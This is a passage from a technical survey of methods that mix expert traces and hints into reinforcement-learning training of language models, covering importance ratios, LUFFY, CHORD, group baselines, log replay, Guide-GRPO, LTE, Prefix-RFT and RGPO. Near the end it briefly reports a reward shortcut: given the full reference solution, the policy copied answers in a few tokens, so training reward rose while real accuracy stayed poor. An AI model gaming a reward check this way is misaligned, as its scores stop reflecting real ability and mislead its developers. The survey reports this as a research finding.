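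Lv and colleagues also state that every gradient in their framework should improve the common objective, given enough data and suitable assumptions about its distribution. In this example the gradients are exact, but a small step on SFT alone makes $J_\lambda$ worse for any $\lambda$ below about 0.03.

At a maximum of $J_\lambda$, the total gradient is zero, so the reward gradient and $\lambda$ times the SFT gradient cancel. Either both are zero, which requires that imitating the expert perfectly also maximises the reward, or they point in opposite directions. The value of $\lambda$ determines how the final policy trades off reward against imitation.

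The aims of imitation and reward diverge more on some tasks than on others. On mathematics, pure RL lengthened the responses of Zhang and colleagues' model from 659 to 1,423 tokens, closer to the expert's 6,132. On tool use, it shortened them from 147 to 118 tokens, while the expert's averaged 315, so imitation and reward pushed response length in opposite directions.

With $\gamma = 0$, HPT's switch applies SFT only to prompts that yield no RL gradient, so the two losses don't conflict on the same prompt. This doesn't depend on the common objective. Any remaining conflict is between different prompts, through the parameters they share.

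## Correcting for data the model did not generate

The policy gradient is an average over responses generated by the policy. Expert responses follow a different distribution, so averaging over them gives the gradient of a different quantity. RL researchers call this problem distribution mismatch. The standard correction is the importance ratio, which PPO already applies to slightly stale rollouts. Computing this ratio for expert traces requires the probability that the expert assigned to each trace, which developers rarely have. An exact correction would also remove most of what the model could learn from the traces, because it gives little weight to responses the policy is unlikely to generate.

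### The importance-weighted gradient

Write $\pi_{\text{demo}}$, as before, for the distribution that the expert traces come from. To derive the correction, write the policy gradient as a sum over all possible responses, then multiply and divide each term by $\pi_{\text{demo}}$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{demo}}}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

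Suppose the policy writes a short solution 80% of the time and a long one 10% of the time, while the expert writes them 20% and 70% of the time. Each short solution in the expert's data then gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each long one gets a weight of 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14. With these weights, the expert's data give, on average, the same gradient as the policy's own samples. This works only if the expert has some chance of writing every response the policy might write, because weighting can't restore a response missing from the data.

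The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, and this product becomes useless over a long text. If the policy were 0.9 times as likely as the expert to write each token of an average CHORD mathematics trace (6,132 tokens), the ratio for the trace would be below $10^{-280}$. PPO and GRPO avoid this problem by giving each token its own ratio. This corrects for the choice of that token but not for the text before it, which the policy might never have written. The resulting error is small for rollouts from a policy a few updates old but can be large for an expert trace.

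Importance weighting recovers the gradient that the policy would have obtained from its own samples. On a problem the policy never solves, that gradient is zero, so a perfectly corrected expert trace would provide no learning signal. The trace can help on such a problem only if the correction is incomplete. The methods below differ in how strongly they raise the probability of each expert token.

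### Setting the expert's probability to 1

Datasets of expert traces often contain only the text, not the expert's token probabilities, which form the denominator of the importance ratio. A developer with access to the expert could recover them by running the traces through it, but this takes computation, and the expert and the policy may divide text into tokens differently. If the expert's tokeniser treats "isosceles" as one token and the policy's splits it into three, the expert gives no separate probability for each piece.

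Yan and colleagues avoid both problems in their method, LUFFY, by setting the denominator to 1 for every expert token. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption when they test importance weighting, and *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard practice.

Setting the denominator to 1 assumes that the expert would write exactly this trace every time. But the expert samples its text, so its probabilities are often lower and the true ratios higher. The error is largest where the expert was least certain. Suppose it chose "however" with probability 0.2 and the policy gives that word probability 0.1. The true ratio is 0.5, but the assumption makes it 0.1. For a token the expert was certain of, the two ratios agree. The assumption therefore gives too little weight to the points where the expert's reasoning could have gone another way, compared with its routine text.

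Yan and colleagues support their method with a convergence theorem. It assumes that the objective is smooth, with constant $L$, that no gradient is larger than $\sigma$, and that every ratio lies between $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$. After $K$ updates,

$$\min_{k}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2 \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,(J^* - J_0)\,L\,w_{\max}}{K\,w_{\min}}}$$

where $J_0$ is the starting value of the objective and $J^*$ its best value. The bound shrinks as $K$ grows, so the gradient must come close to zero at some point in training. The paper states that the guarantee holds for any well-defined expert distribution and survives setting the expert's probability to 1.

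The theorem doesn't cover that choice. With a denominator of 1, the ratio is the policy's probability for the token. It can't exceed 1, but it can get arbitrarily close to 0 because LUFFY doesn't clip it. If the least likely expert token has probability 0.0001, $w_{\max}/w_{\min}$ can reach 10,000, and reaching the same bound then takes 10,000 times as many updates as with equal weights.

A lower limit on the ratios would not be enough, because the proof also requires the weighted gradients to point, on average, in the direction of $\nabla J$. True importance ratios ensure this, but arbitrary bounded weights can reverse the direction of the update. For example, two samples with gradients of +3 and −1 have an average of +1, but with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 the weighted gradients average −0.3. The proof does not account for this because it moves the weight outside the average, as if all samples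 had the same weight.

Even a valid convergence guarantee would only ensure that training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, and a policy that fails every attempt is already at such a point. The case for LUFFY therefore depends on its experiments.

### How hard each loss pushes an expert token

For every token in its vocabulary, the policy computes a raw score called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability of the expert's token. Raising that token's logit by a small amount raises $\log p$ at the rate $1-p$ and raises $p$ itself at the rate $p(1-p)$. SFT maximises $\log p$. A ratio with denominator 1 makes the objective proportional to $p$. The table gives the upward push on the logit under these two losses and under two alternatives, with the advantage and $\lambda$ both set to 1:

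| Loss on the expert token | Push | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | $1-p$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Ratio with denominator 1 | $p(1-p)$ | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| LUFFY's shaped ratio | $0.1\,p(1-p)/(p+0.1)^2$ | 0.082 | 0.069 | 0.0043 |
| CHORD's token weight | $p(1-p)^2$ | 0.0098 | 0.125 | 0.0024 |

SFT pushes the unfamiliar token at $p = 0.01$ twice as hard as the token at $p = 0.5$. With the ratio, the update instead pushes the token at 0.5 about 25 times as hard as the unfamiliar one. Yan and colleagues call this "hacking" of the mixed objective. The model raises its score on the expert trace by raising the probability of tokens that were already likely, and it learns little from the unfamiliar tokens that might carry the expert's skill.

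Importance weighting is supposed to have this effect. In on-policy RL, the policy samples a token of probability $p$ a fraction $p$ of the time, and each sample pushes the token's logit by $1-p$ times the advantage. The average push is therefore $p(1-p)$ times the advantage, as in the second row. The correction makes the expert's tokens behave like the policy's own samples, which removes the benefit of their being new.

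Setting the importance ratio's denominator to 1 also speeds up entropy collapse. When one of two possible tokens rises in probability from 0.5 to 0.95, the entropy at that position falls from 0.69 to 0.20 nats. Yan and colleagues found that entropy fell much faster with an expert trace in the group and a denominator of 1 than in on-policy RL. The trace probably adds to the collapse because its advantage is never negative, so it never pushes a favoured token's probability back down.

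Zhang and colleagues saw the same collapse when they weighted the SFT loss by this ratio. Without the ratio, entropy rose sharply instead. Suppose the policy gives its preferred word a probability of 0.98 and the expert's word 0.02, so the entropy is 0.10. Plain SFT strongly raises the probability of the expert's word, and as that word replaces the preferred one, the policy passes through an even split, where the entropy is 0.69. Across thousands of positions, this would disrupt the policy's established way of writing.

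### Reweighting the expert's tokens

LUFFY's remedy is to pass the ratio $r$ through a shaping function,

$$f(r) = \frac{r}{r + c}, \qquad f'(r) = \frac{c}{(r+c)^2}$$

with $c = 0.1$ (Yan and colleagues write $\gamma$ for $c$). The derivative multiplies the push. It is 8.3 at a probability of 0.01 and 0.09 at 0.95, so unfamiliar tokens gain and familiar ones lose. The push is strongest, at 0.23, when the token's probability is about 0.08. Shaping doesn't restore SFT, however. A token with probability 0.0001 gets a push of 0.001, against almost 1 under SFT. LUFFY therefore concentrates on tokens that the policy finds unlikely but possible.

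The paper also argues informally that shaping reduces the variance of the weights, but the argument assumes the ratios average 1. With a denominator of 1, no ratio can exceed 1, so their average is below 1. Part of the claimed reduction comes from shrinking the weights, which weakens the signal too.

The ablations are stronger evidence. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without each component and averaged its accuracy, in per cent, over six mathematics benchmarks:

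| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| On-policy RL | 45.5 |
| On-policy RL, shaping applied | 42.0 |
| On-policy RL, clipping removed | 44.9 |
| Expert trace added, denominator 1 | 44.4 |
| Expert trace added, with shaping | 47.8 |
| Expert trace added, with shaping, clipping removed from the policy's own rollouts | 50.1 |

Adding the trace without shaping lowered the final score by 1.1 points. That run improved quickly at first, then levelled off and ended near the score of on-policy RL, as one would expect if its exploration had collapsed. Shaping raised the score by 3.4 points when the group contained a trace and lowered it by 3.5 when it didn't, so its benefit is specific to expert data.

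LUFFY's best score, 50.1, is probably somewhat too high. It matches the score for the best of the five values of $c$ compared, so the researchers seem to have chosen $c$ on the test benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues later got 48.4 when they ran LUFFY themselves.

CHORD instead multiplies the SFT loss on each expert token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's probability for that token. This weight is largest at $p = 0.5$ and near zero at both ends, which limits how much very unlikely tokens disrupt the policy and how much it further raises the probability of likely ones. The gradient on the token's logit has size $p(1-p)^2$, which peaks at $p = 1/3$. The optimiser must treat the weight as a constant. Otherwise, the policy could reduce the loss on an unlikely expert token by making that token even less likely, because the weighted loss $-p(1-p)\log p$ goes to zero as $p$ approaches 0 as well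 as 1.

CHORD gives a token at $p = 0.01$ no more weight than does the ratio Yan and colleagues blame for the hacking. The two differ mainly on high-probability tokens, and at $p = 0.95$ CHORD's weight is only a twentieth as large. If CHORD's weighting prevents entropy collapse, much of the effect must therefore come from smaller updates on familiar tokens rather than stronger learning from very unfamiliar ones.

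Zhang and colleagues report that it does. With this weight and a fixed $\mu$ of 0.1 ($\lambda$ of 0.11), the entropy neither spiked nor collapsed early. They compared the result with CHORD's decaying schedule, which has no token weights:

| | Pure RL | Decaying schedule | Token weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | 13.2 | 18.1 | 18.2 |
| AIME 2025 accuracy (%) | 8.5 | 17.9 | 17.2 |
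| MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | 45.8 | 43.3 | 56.2 |
| Mean response length on mathematics (tokens) | 1,423 | 6,081 | 2,444 |

The two versions perform about equally on competition mathematics. The token weights helped most on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and the policy trained with them wrote much shorter answers than the expert. It seems to have gained as much mathematical skill as the other version without adopting the expert's verbosity.

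A comparison with plain SFT suggests that how the expert data's influence is distributed across tokens matters, as well as its total size. Because $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 0.25, the token weights reduce that total at least fourfold, and a smaller $\lambda$ might have done the same. But Zhang and colleagues also tried plain SFT at a $\mu$ of 0.02, without significant gain over pure RL. At that setting, plain SFT gives a token at $p = 0.5$ a similar push to the one it gets with the token weights (0.010 against 0.014), but it pushes a token at $p = 0.01$ about 18 times as hard.

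They also tried other weights. The mathematics runs in this comparison used a looser setup and lasted 400 steps, so their scores differ from those above:

| Weight on each expert token | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert data (pure RL) | 55.0 | 12.6 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 59.7 | 14.0 | 14.2 | 78.5 |
| 1 for the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy, 0 elsewhere | 58.8 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 77.8 |
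| Proportional to entropy | 52.5 | 15.0 | 9.2 | 78.0 |
| $p$, with clipping above 0.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 75.9 |
| A power of $1-p$ (focal loss) | 34.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 73.4 |

The focal loss did far worse than using no expert data. Its weight is close to 1 for very unlikely tokens, so it trains on them almost as strongly as plain SFT does, and close to 0 for likely ones. This suggests that the damage from plain SFT comes from the unlikely tokens.

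Zhong and colleagues argue that all these objectives are softened forms of SFT, and the formulas support this. LUFFY and CHORD both multiply SFT's gradient by a factor that peaks at 0.25, at $p = 0.1$ for LUFFY and $p = 0.5$ for CHORD. Zhong and colleagues' own loss keeps SFT's full gradient on tokens with probability above 0.1, reduces it in proportion to $p$ below that, and weights the whole term by $\lambda = 0.2$ ($\alpha$ in their notation).

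They then tried the other losses in their own training method, which also has the policy complete partial expert traces. Average math accuracy was 49.1% with their loss, 48.9% with CHORD's and 48.2% with LUFFY's. These small gaps suggest that softening SFT in some way matters more than the exact curve. Yan and colleagues provide a rough comparison without softening. When they added a plain SFT loss on the same traces to the loss on seven rollouts, accuracy was 40.1%, lower than with on-policy RL, and the model's answers were even longer than the expert's.

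Results for entropy-based selection are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues got good results by training only on the 5% most uncertain tokens. When Zhong and colleagues tested a rule that keeps the most uncertain 20% of tokens, entropy collapsed and accuracy fell to 46.9%. The two teams used different models and training methods, so there isn't yet a reliable ranking of these rules.

Softening has a drawback on the hardest prompts, where the expert's solution is likely to be least familiar to the policy. Lv and colleagues found that plain SFT beat a LUFFY-style loss on prompts that a small policy always failed (see the previous section). A strong update does less harm when the policy has no successful behaviour on the prompt to lose.

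### Why clipping doesn't suit expert tokens

For the policy's own rollouts, a ratio's distance from 1 measures how far the policy has moved since sampling, and clipping limits that movement. For an expert token with a denominator of 1, the ratio starts at the policy's probability for that token, which is between 0 and 1. Its distance from 1 then measures how unlikely the token is under the policy, not how far the policy has moved.

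Yan and colleagues omit clipping for expert tokens because they say it would be "imbalanced". The ratio for these tokens can fall far below the clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2 but can never rise above it. How much harm clipping would do depends on the implementation. If the code simply clips the ratio, every expert token with a probability below 0.8 loses its gradient, including all the unfamiliar ones. PPO's full formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so when the advantage is positive, clipping takes effect only if the ratio exceeds 1.2. LUFFY uses only expert traces whose final answer a checker has confirmed, so their advantages are never negative, and omitting the clip changes nothing under PPO's formula.

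LUFFY also removes the clip from the policy's own rollouts, a separate change that raised accuracy by 2.3 points in the ablation table. Yan and colleagues observed that the clip was active more often when the group contained an expert trace, and they argue that it held back learning.

That gain depends on fairly fresh rollouts. Zhong and colleagues found LUFFY unstable late in training even at its standard setting of two updates per batch of rollouts. With four updates, it collapsed midway through the run and its entropy exploded. Their own method, which clips the policy's rollouts, stayed stable in both settings. The two methods differ in other ways, but removing the clip from theirs also made it unstable and lowered its scores. The clipping limits needed tuning too. An upper limit of 1.24 worked best, while the usual 1.2 led to entropy collapse.

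### What the expert trace does to the group baseline

Reweighting tokens deals with the ratio, but a trace placed in the rollout group also changes the baseline. LUFFY's groups contain seven rollouts and one expert trace. If three of the seven rollouts are correct, then without the trace the mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so correct rollouts get an advantage of +1.15 and wrong ones get −0.87. With the trace, four of the eight responses are correct and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct responses, including the trace, get +1 and wrong ones get −1.

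LUFFY does not divide by the standard deviation in its experiments. Without that division, the trace lowers the advantage of the correct rollouts from +0.57 to +0.50 and that of the wrong ones from −0.43 to −0.50.

The seven rollouts' advantages no longer sum to zero. With division by the standard deviation, they sum to 3 − 4 = −1, and the trace's +1 brings the group's total to zero. At the first update on a batch, this mostly doesn't bias the gradient against the policy's own rollouts. Shifting a baseline by a constant doesn't change the average policy gradient, and a trace that is always correct adds a constant to the sum of the rewards. Without the division, the average gradient from the policy's rollouts therefore stays the same apart from a small change of scale. With the division, the trace also changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

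The drawback is extra noise, which is easiest to see when all seven rollouts fail. Without the division, the trace gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. None of the policy's own answers is correct, so the updates from the failures cancel over many batches. In any one batch, though, they lower the probability of the seven wrong answers that were sampled, and that probability can move to other wrong answers.

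*Improving DAPO from a Mixed-Policy Perspective* (Tan and Li, 2025) proposes separate baselines, comparing rollouts only with other rollouts and expert responses only with other expert responses. This keeps expert rewards from affecting the rollouts' advantages, but the expert's signal can disappear. If a prompt has only one expert trace, or several that are all correct, each trace's reward equals the group mean and the spread is zero. The formula then gives 0/0, which code would normally turn into an advantage of zero. Separate baselines therefore need a live expert that sometimes fails. Even then, they rank the expert's responses against one another regardless of whether the policy needs help with the prompt.

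Their second proposal pools the expert's responses with the policy's failures. In the example, one trace and four failures have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the trace gets +2 and each failure −0.5. This restores the expert's signal, but the policy's three correct rollouts now form a separate group with identical rewards, so their advantages are zero. The proposal also puts the expert's probability in the denominator of the ratio for the failed rollouts, although the policy generated them and its own sampling probabilities are available. The paper reports no experiments, and its theoretical claim that the combined gradient is zero only when each part is zero is wrong, because two non-zero gradients can cancel.

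A better arrangement measures the expert against the policy but leaves the expert out of the policy's baseline. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for responses that the policy and a stronger model write together. Ordinary rollouts receive normal GRPO advantages among themselves. A guided response $y$ receives

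$$A(y) = \alpha\,\frac{\max(r(y) - \bar r_{\text{on}},\, 0)}{r_{\text{range}}}$$

where $\bar r_{\text{on}}$ is the mean reward of the ordinary rollouts and $r_{\text{range}}$ is the fixed gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The weight $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 over 120 steps. The next table applies each rule to a group of seven rollouts and one correct trace, with $\alpha = 1$:

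| Baseline | Correct rollout (3 of 7 correct) | Wrong rollout (3 of 7) | Trace (3 of 7) | Wrong rollout (0 of 7) | Trace (0 of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | +1.15 | −0.87 | none | 0 | none |
| Shared | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Shared, no division by $\sigma$ | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.125 | +0.875 |
| Separate | +1.15 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trace measured against rollout mean | +1.15 | −0.87 | +0.57 | 0 | +1.00 |

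The last rule keeps the shared baseline's most useful feature, which is that the trace gets the most weight where the policy does worst. It also avoids the noisy updates on prompts where every rollout fails.

The maximum in the formula gives a failed guided response an advantage of zero, so bad guidance adds no gradient of its own. However, the loss divides by the number of tokens in all responses, including guided ones, so long failed guided responses still shrink the contribution of the ordinary rollouts. Jiang and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that their method can do no worse than standard GRPO, even with a misleading expert.

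On Qwen2.5-7B, their full method averaged 46.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for LUFFY. But the two methods also train on different text, so the comparison can't show how much the baseline contributed.

### Replaying batches from other RL runs

Off-policy data sometimes include sampling probabilities. An RL run computes the probability of every token it samples, and a developer can save these probabilities along with the text and the rewards. In *Replay, Don't Resample*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026) use such logs to combine several specialised models into one.

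They started from a supervised checkpoint of Qwen3-4B and trained three copies with GRPO for 300 steps each, one on mathematics with a Python tool, one on question answering with a search engine and one on database queries. The logs contained about 460,000 responses. A student then started from the same checkpoint and replayed them in order, so that its step 50 used the batches from step 50 of all three runs. The importance ratio divides the student's probability for a token by the saved one:

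$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{d}_{k,\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi^{d}_{k,\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch for domain $d$ at step $k$. The denominator is now a real probability, so ordinary clipping makes sense again.

The student stayed close to the policies that had generated its data. With the GRPO loss alone, the average gap between its log-probabilities and the saved ones never exceeded 0.026, a probability ratio within about 3% of 1. Some of that gap came from the usual numerical mismatch between generation and training software. Clipping affected at most 0.3% of tokens. The full method adds a second loss that pulls the student towards the final specialists' token probabilities, which moved it further from the policies that had generated the early logs. The gap peaked at 0.126 around step 20, and clipping affected 4% of tokens.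 Both figures fell as the logs came from later in the specialists' training.

The student trained with the GRPO loss alone averaged 57.7% over the three domains, close to the specialists' 59.3%. Ordinary GRPO on all three tasks at once averaged 52.5%, though it used 576 responses per step, while the replay used 1,536. The full method averaged 58.6%. It trained in 9 hours, compared with 22 for ordinary GRPO, because it generated no text.

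With the GRPO loss, shuffling the steps lowered the score from 57.7% to 54.6%. The saved probabilities were as accurate as before, but batches from every stage of the specialists' training arrived in random order, and many came from policies far from the student. In the full method, shuffling kept both the probability gap and the share of clipped tokens high. A correct ratio can limit the influence of data from distant policies, but it can't make those data as useful as data from policies close to the student.

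The importance ratio may have contributed little. Yue and colleagues also trained a student with plain SFT, which uses no ratio, on every logged response, including the failures. It scored 57.5% with the responses in their original order and 53.7% with them shuffled. Clipping can't explain that drop, because SFT doesn't clip. They suggest that the ordered runs benefit from finishing on the specialists' latest and best responses, while the shuffled runs fit a mixture of early and late behaviour. When the data stay close to the policy throughout training, uncorrected SFT does almost as well as the importance-weighted loss.

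## Guidance that stays close to the model's own outputs

Reweighting limits the damage from expert text, but the text is still unlike what the policy would generate. A developer can instead have the current policy generate the training text with help, such as a hint in the prompt, the opening of an expert trace, or a reference solution to rework. In a related technique, on-policy distillation, the policy generates text without help and a second model scores each token.

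### Rollouts written with a hint

Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) introduce Guide-GRPO in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*. They gave GPT-4o each training problem with its human-written solution and asked for three to five hints that suggest an approach without carrying out the key steps. The policy first tries each problem without hints. If every attempt fails, it makes the same number of new attempts with the hints in the prompt, and all the attempts form one group for computing advantages. The loss uses the probability of each hinted attempt given the problem alone, because the finished model will have to work without hints.

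The current policy wrote these rollouts, but they are still off-policy. They come from $\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x, h)$, where $h$ is the hint, whereas the loss concerns $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. There are two candidates for the importance ratio:

$$\rho_t^{\text{hinted}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})} \qquad\qquad \rho_t^{\text{unhinted}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

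The hinted denominator is the probability with which the policy actually sampled the token, so it gives the correct ratio for that token. With expert traces this number is often missing, but here the developer can record it. The unhinted denominator treats the rollout as if the policy had written it without help, and every ratio starts at 1. The table shows the upward push on a token's logit at the first update, for a successful rollout with an advantage of 1:

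| Token | Probability with hint | Probability without | Push, hinted denominator | Push, unhinted denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested by the hint | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Routine | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Made less likely by the hint | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.30 |

The gradient in the unhinted column is the SFT gradient multiplied by the advantage, so it is largest for tokens the policy was unlikely to choose on its own. Nath and colleagues found that using this gradient made training unstable.

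With the hinted denominator, training diverged at about 50 steps under PPO's usual clipping and was stable without it. The paper's explanation is that hinted rollouts have small ratios, which clipping inflates. That explanation is incomplete if the code follows PPO's formula, because at ratios below 0.8, clipping removes the gradient only from failed rollouts. The loss then no longer discourages the tokens that the hint introduced into failed rollouts, while successful rollouts keep their full gradient. That imbalance may have caused the divergence, but the paper doesn't test this.

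Even with the hinted model's probabilities in the denominator, per-token ratios correct only part of the mismatch. If a hint makes three tokens in a 100-token solution ten times as likely and leaves the others unchanged, the ratio for the whole solution is 0.001. Weighting the solution by this ratio would remove most of the signal, as an exact correction does with expert traces. With a separate ratio for each token, 97 tokens keep their full weight and three keep a tenth of theirs.

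On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Guide-GRPO averaged 51.0% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for GRPO and 40.4% for SFT on the human solutions. With the context length doubled to 8,000 tokens, the gain over GRPO shrank to 0.3 points on this model but was 3.4 points on a 32-billion-parameter model. Guide-GRPO makes extra attempts on every failed problem, so some of its advantage may come from the additional sampling.

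### When to offer a hint

Nath and colleagues compared three rules for giving hints:

| Rule | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Only when every unhinted attempt fails | 51.0 |
| When fewer than a quarter of attempts succeed | 50.5 |
| Always | 41.0 |

The untrained model scored 38.4%, so constant hints removed most of the gain from training. The scores for the first two rules are too close to show which rule is better. The third rule puts hints in every rollout, so the policy also gets no practice working without them, and the comparison doesn't show whether this or the excess hints caused the lower score. The paper's proof that selective hinting is at least as good as constant hinting has a sign error, so this experiment is the only support for that claim.

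### Hints made from the policy's own mistakes

*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LTE, a method that works without expert solutions. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, LTE adds the wrong final answers to the prompt, with an instruction to avoid them. If some attempts hit the length limit, it also adds an instruction to reason concisely. The policy then makes eight more attempts, and any correct ones replace randomly chosen failures in the original group.

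They also ran a version with the extra attempts but no hints, which separates the effect of the hints from that of the extra attempts. Guide-GRPO mixes the two. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the average over six mathematics benchmarks was 44.0% for GRPO, 41.7% with unhinted extra attempts and 49.0% with LTE. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 34.8%, 36.5% and 39.6%. The hints therefore raised accuracy more than the extra attempts did. LTE took around 30% more training time than GRPO, but on the larger model, an LTE checkpoint trained for no longer than the GRPO run still scored 4.6 points higher.

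LTE's published formula uses the hinted denominator, but Tang and colleagues set it to 1 in their runs to save computation, as LUFFY does for expert traces. Treating the hinted successes as ordinary on-policy rollouts, which amounts to using the unhinted denominator, lowered the smaller model's score by only 1.5 points. This is much milder than the instability in Guide-GRPO. The difference may arise because LTE trains only on correct hinted rollouts, whereas Guide-GRPO also trains on failed ones, which pushes down text that is already unlikely without the hint.

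Another ablation fixed the importance ratio at 1, and the policy learned almost nothing. The paper takes this as evidence that importance sampling is necessary, but the ablation may not test that. The ratio is the only part of PPO's objective that depends on the parameters being trained, so if the code replaced it with a constant, the reward gradient was zero and the policy could not learn from the reward.

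LTE also did slightly better without LUFFY's shaping function (40.3% against 39.6%). Shaping had added 3.4 points with expert traces, so this fits the idea that text written by the policy needs less shaping. LTE depends on short answers because it lists the model's wrong answers in the prompt. Numbers fit easily, but failed programs wouldn't, and Tang and colleagues suggest using summaries for such tasks.

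### Continuing an expert's solution

*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2025) introduces Prefix-RFT, in which one rollout in each group begins with the first part of an expert trace and the policy generates the rest. The whole rollout receives a single advantage. In a group of eight, this advantage is +2.65 if the rollout is the only success, and the update reinforces the expert's opening along with the policy's continuation. If the rollout fails while four others succeed, the advantage is −1, and the update discourages the opening even though it came from a complete expert solution.

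The expert's opening stays in the context during training, so the continuation's ratios start at 1 without correction. The expert tokens' ratios also start at 1, because Huang and colleagues use the ordinary PPO ratio for every token. As a result, unfamiliar expert tokens affect the update as strongly as they would in SFT. To keep them from dominating it, the method sets the advantage to zero for all expert tokens except those where the policy's entropy is highest.

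The method starts with long openings and gradually lowers their minimum length, so the policy writes more and more of the solution. It does this because picking the length uniformly would show the policy the beginnings of solutions far more often than their conclusions.

Zhong and colleagues argue that the continuation is also off-policy because, although the policy generates its tokens, the expert's opening leads to contexts the policy would rarely reach on its own. They found that the policy gave continuation tokens clearly lower probabilities than tokens in its ordinary rollouts. Their method, MOER, therefore applies its softened SFT loss to both the opening and the continuation. The expert's share starts at the whole reasoning trace and falls to a tenth of it. When a continuation ends in a wrong answer, MOER discards it and trains on the full expert trace instead, which requires no extra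 generation.

Removing this fallback lowered MOER's average mathematics score from 49.1% to 46.2%, and training collapsed. Failed continuations are probably the cause. When a failed continuation has a negative advantage, the softened SFT loss lowers the probability of the whole text, including the expert's opening, with no clipping to limit the decrease. Treating continuations as on-policy lowered the score by only 0.2 points, but responses grew excessively long late in training.

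The benefit of partial traces over complete ones is small. A policy trained with the same losses but full expert traces scored 48.6% on mathematics, half a point below MOER, and the gap on three general benchmarks was 0.7 points. The evidence for Prefix-RFT is inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report 51.8% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 45.5% for pure RL, but Zhong and colleagues got 44.3% when they ran the method on the same model and data. Their rerun of LUFFY fell short of its reported score by much less.

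### Reworking a reference solution

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference solution only to help the policy search for its own solutions. The method, RGPO, first collects unguided rollouts and computes the usual RL loss on them. It then gives the policy the problem and part of the reference solution, and has it write its own complete solution. If this solution scores higher than every unguided attempt, RGPO adds an SFT loss on it, weighted by $\lambda$ and conditioned on the problem alone. The method uses no importance ratio, so every token of an accepted solution gets the full SFT gradient.

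The reference solution is split into $N$ segments, and training starts with none visible. After each pass through the data, a problem gains a visible segment if none of its rollouts were correct and loses one if any were. The language-model runs lasted three passes, which makes $N = 2$ under the paper's scheme, so each problem came with none, half or all of the solution.

Phan and colleagues give a simple condition for the help to be worthwhile. Let $p$ be the chance that an unguided attempt succeeds and $s$ the chance that a guided one does after the unguided ones have failed. With $K$ unguided and $K_g$ guided attempts, the chance of finding at least one correct solution is

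$$1 - (1-p)^K (1-s)^{K_g}$$

Combining $K$ unguided attempts with $K_g$ guided ones is more likely to find a solution than $K + K_g$ unguided attempts exactly when the guided success rate $s$ exceeds the unguided rate $p$. If $p = 0.01$ and $s = 0.2$, eight unguided attempts find a solution 8% of the time, while four unguided and four guided attempts find one 61% of the time. Finding a solution more often doesn't guarantee that training on it will help.

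A simulation illustrates the value of accepting only improvements. Problems consisted of short sequences of decisions, some of which the starting policy had not learned to make, and the reference solution was wrong on three of the eight kinds of hard decision. RGPO solved 99.5% of the hard test problems, SFT on the reference solved 12.8%, and GRPO solved none. Without its acceptance test, RGPO did about as well as SFT. RGPO accepted only 7.4 guided solutions per run on average. This was enough because the same hard decisions recurred across problems, which may happen less often in real problems.

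With Qwen2.5-3B, RGPO averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7% for GRPO and 21.8% for the best competing method. It beat that competitor by only 0.2 points on AIME, the hardest benchmark, so almost all of its lead came from the other three. The small lead on AIME is disappointing for a method aimed at problems the policy can't solve alone.

The acceptance test can also pass responses with faulty reasoning when the reward checks only the final answer, because a policy that sees the whole reference solution can copy its answer. The paper found a related shortcut in runs that always showed the full solution. Responses shrank to a few tokens and training reward rose sharply, but accuracy without hints stayed poor.

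With all these methods, the policy may also fail even with help, leaving no output worth reinforcing. The developer must then reveal more of the answer, fall back on expert text as MOER does, or skip the problem.

### A theory of when guidance helps

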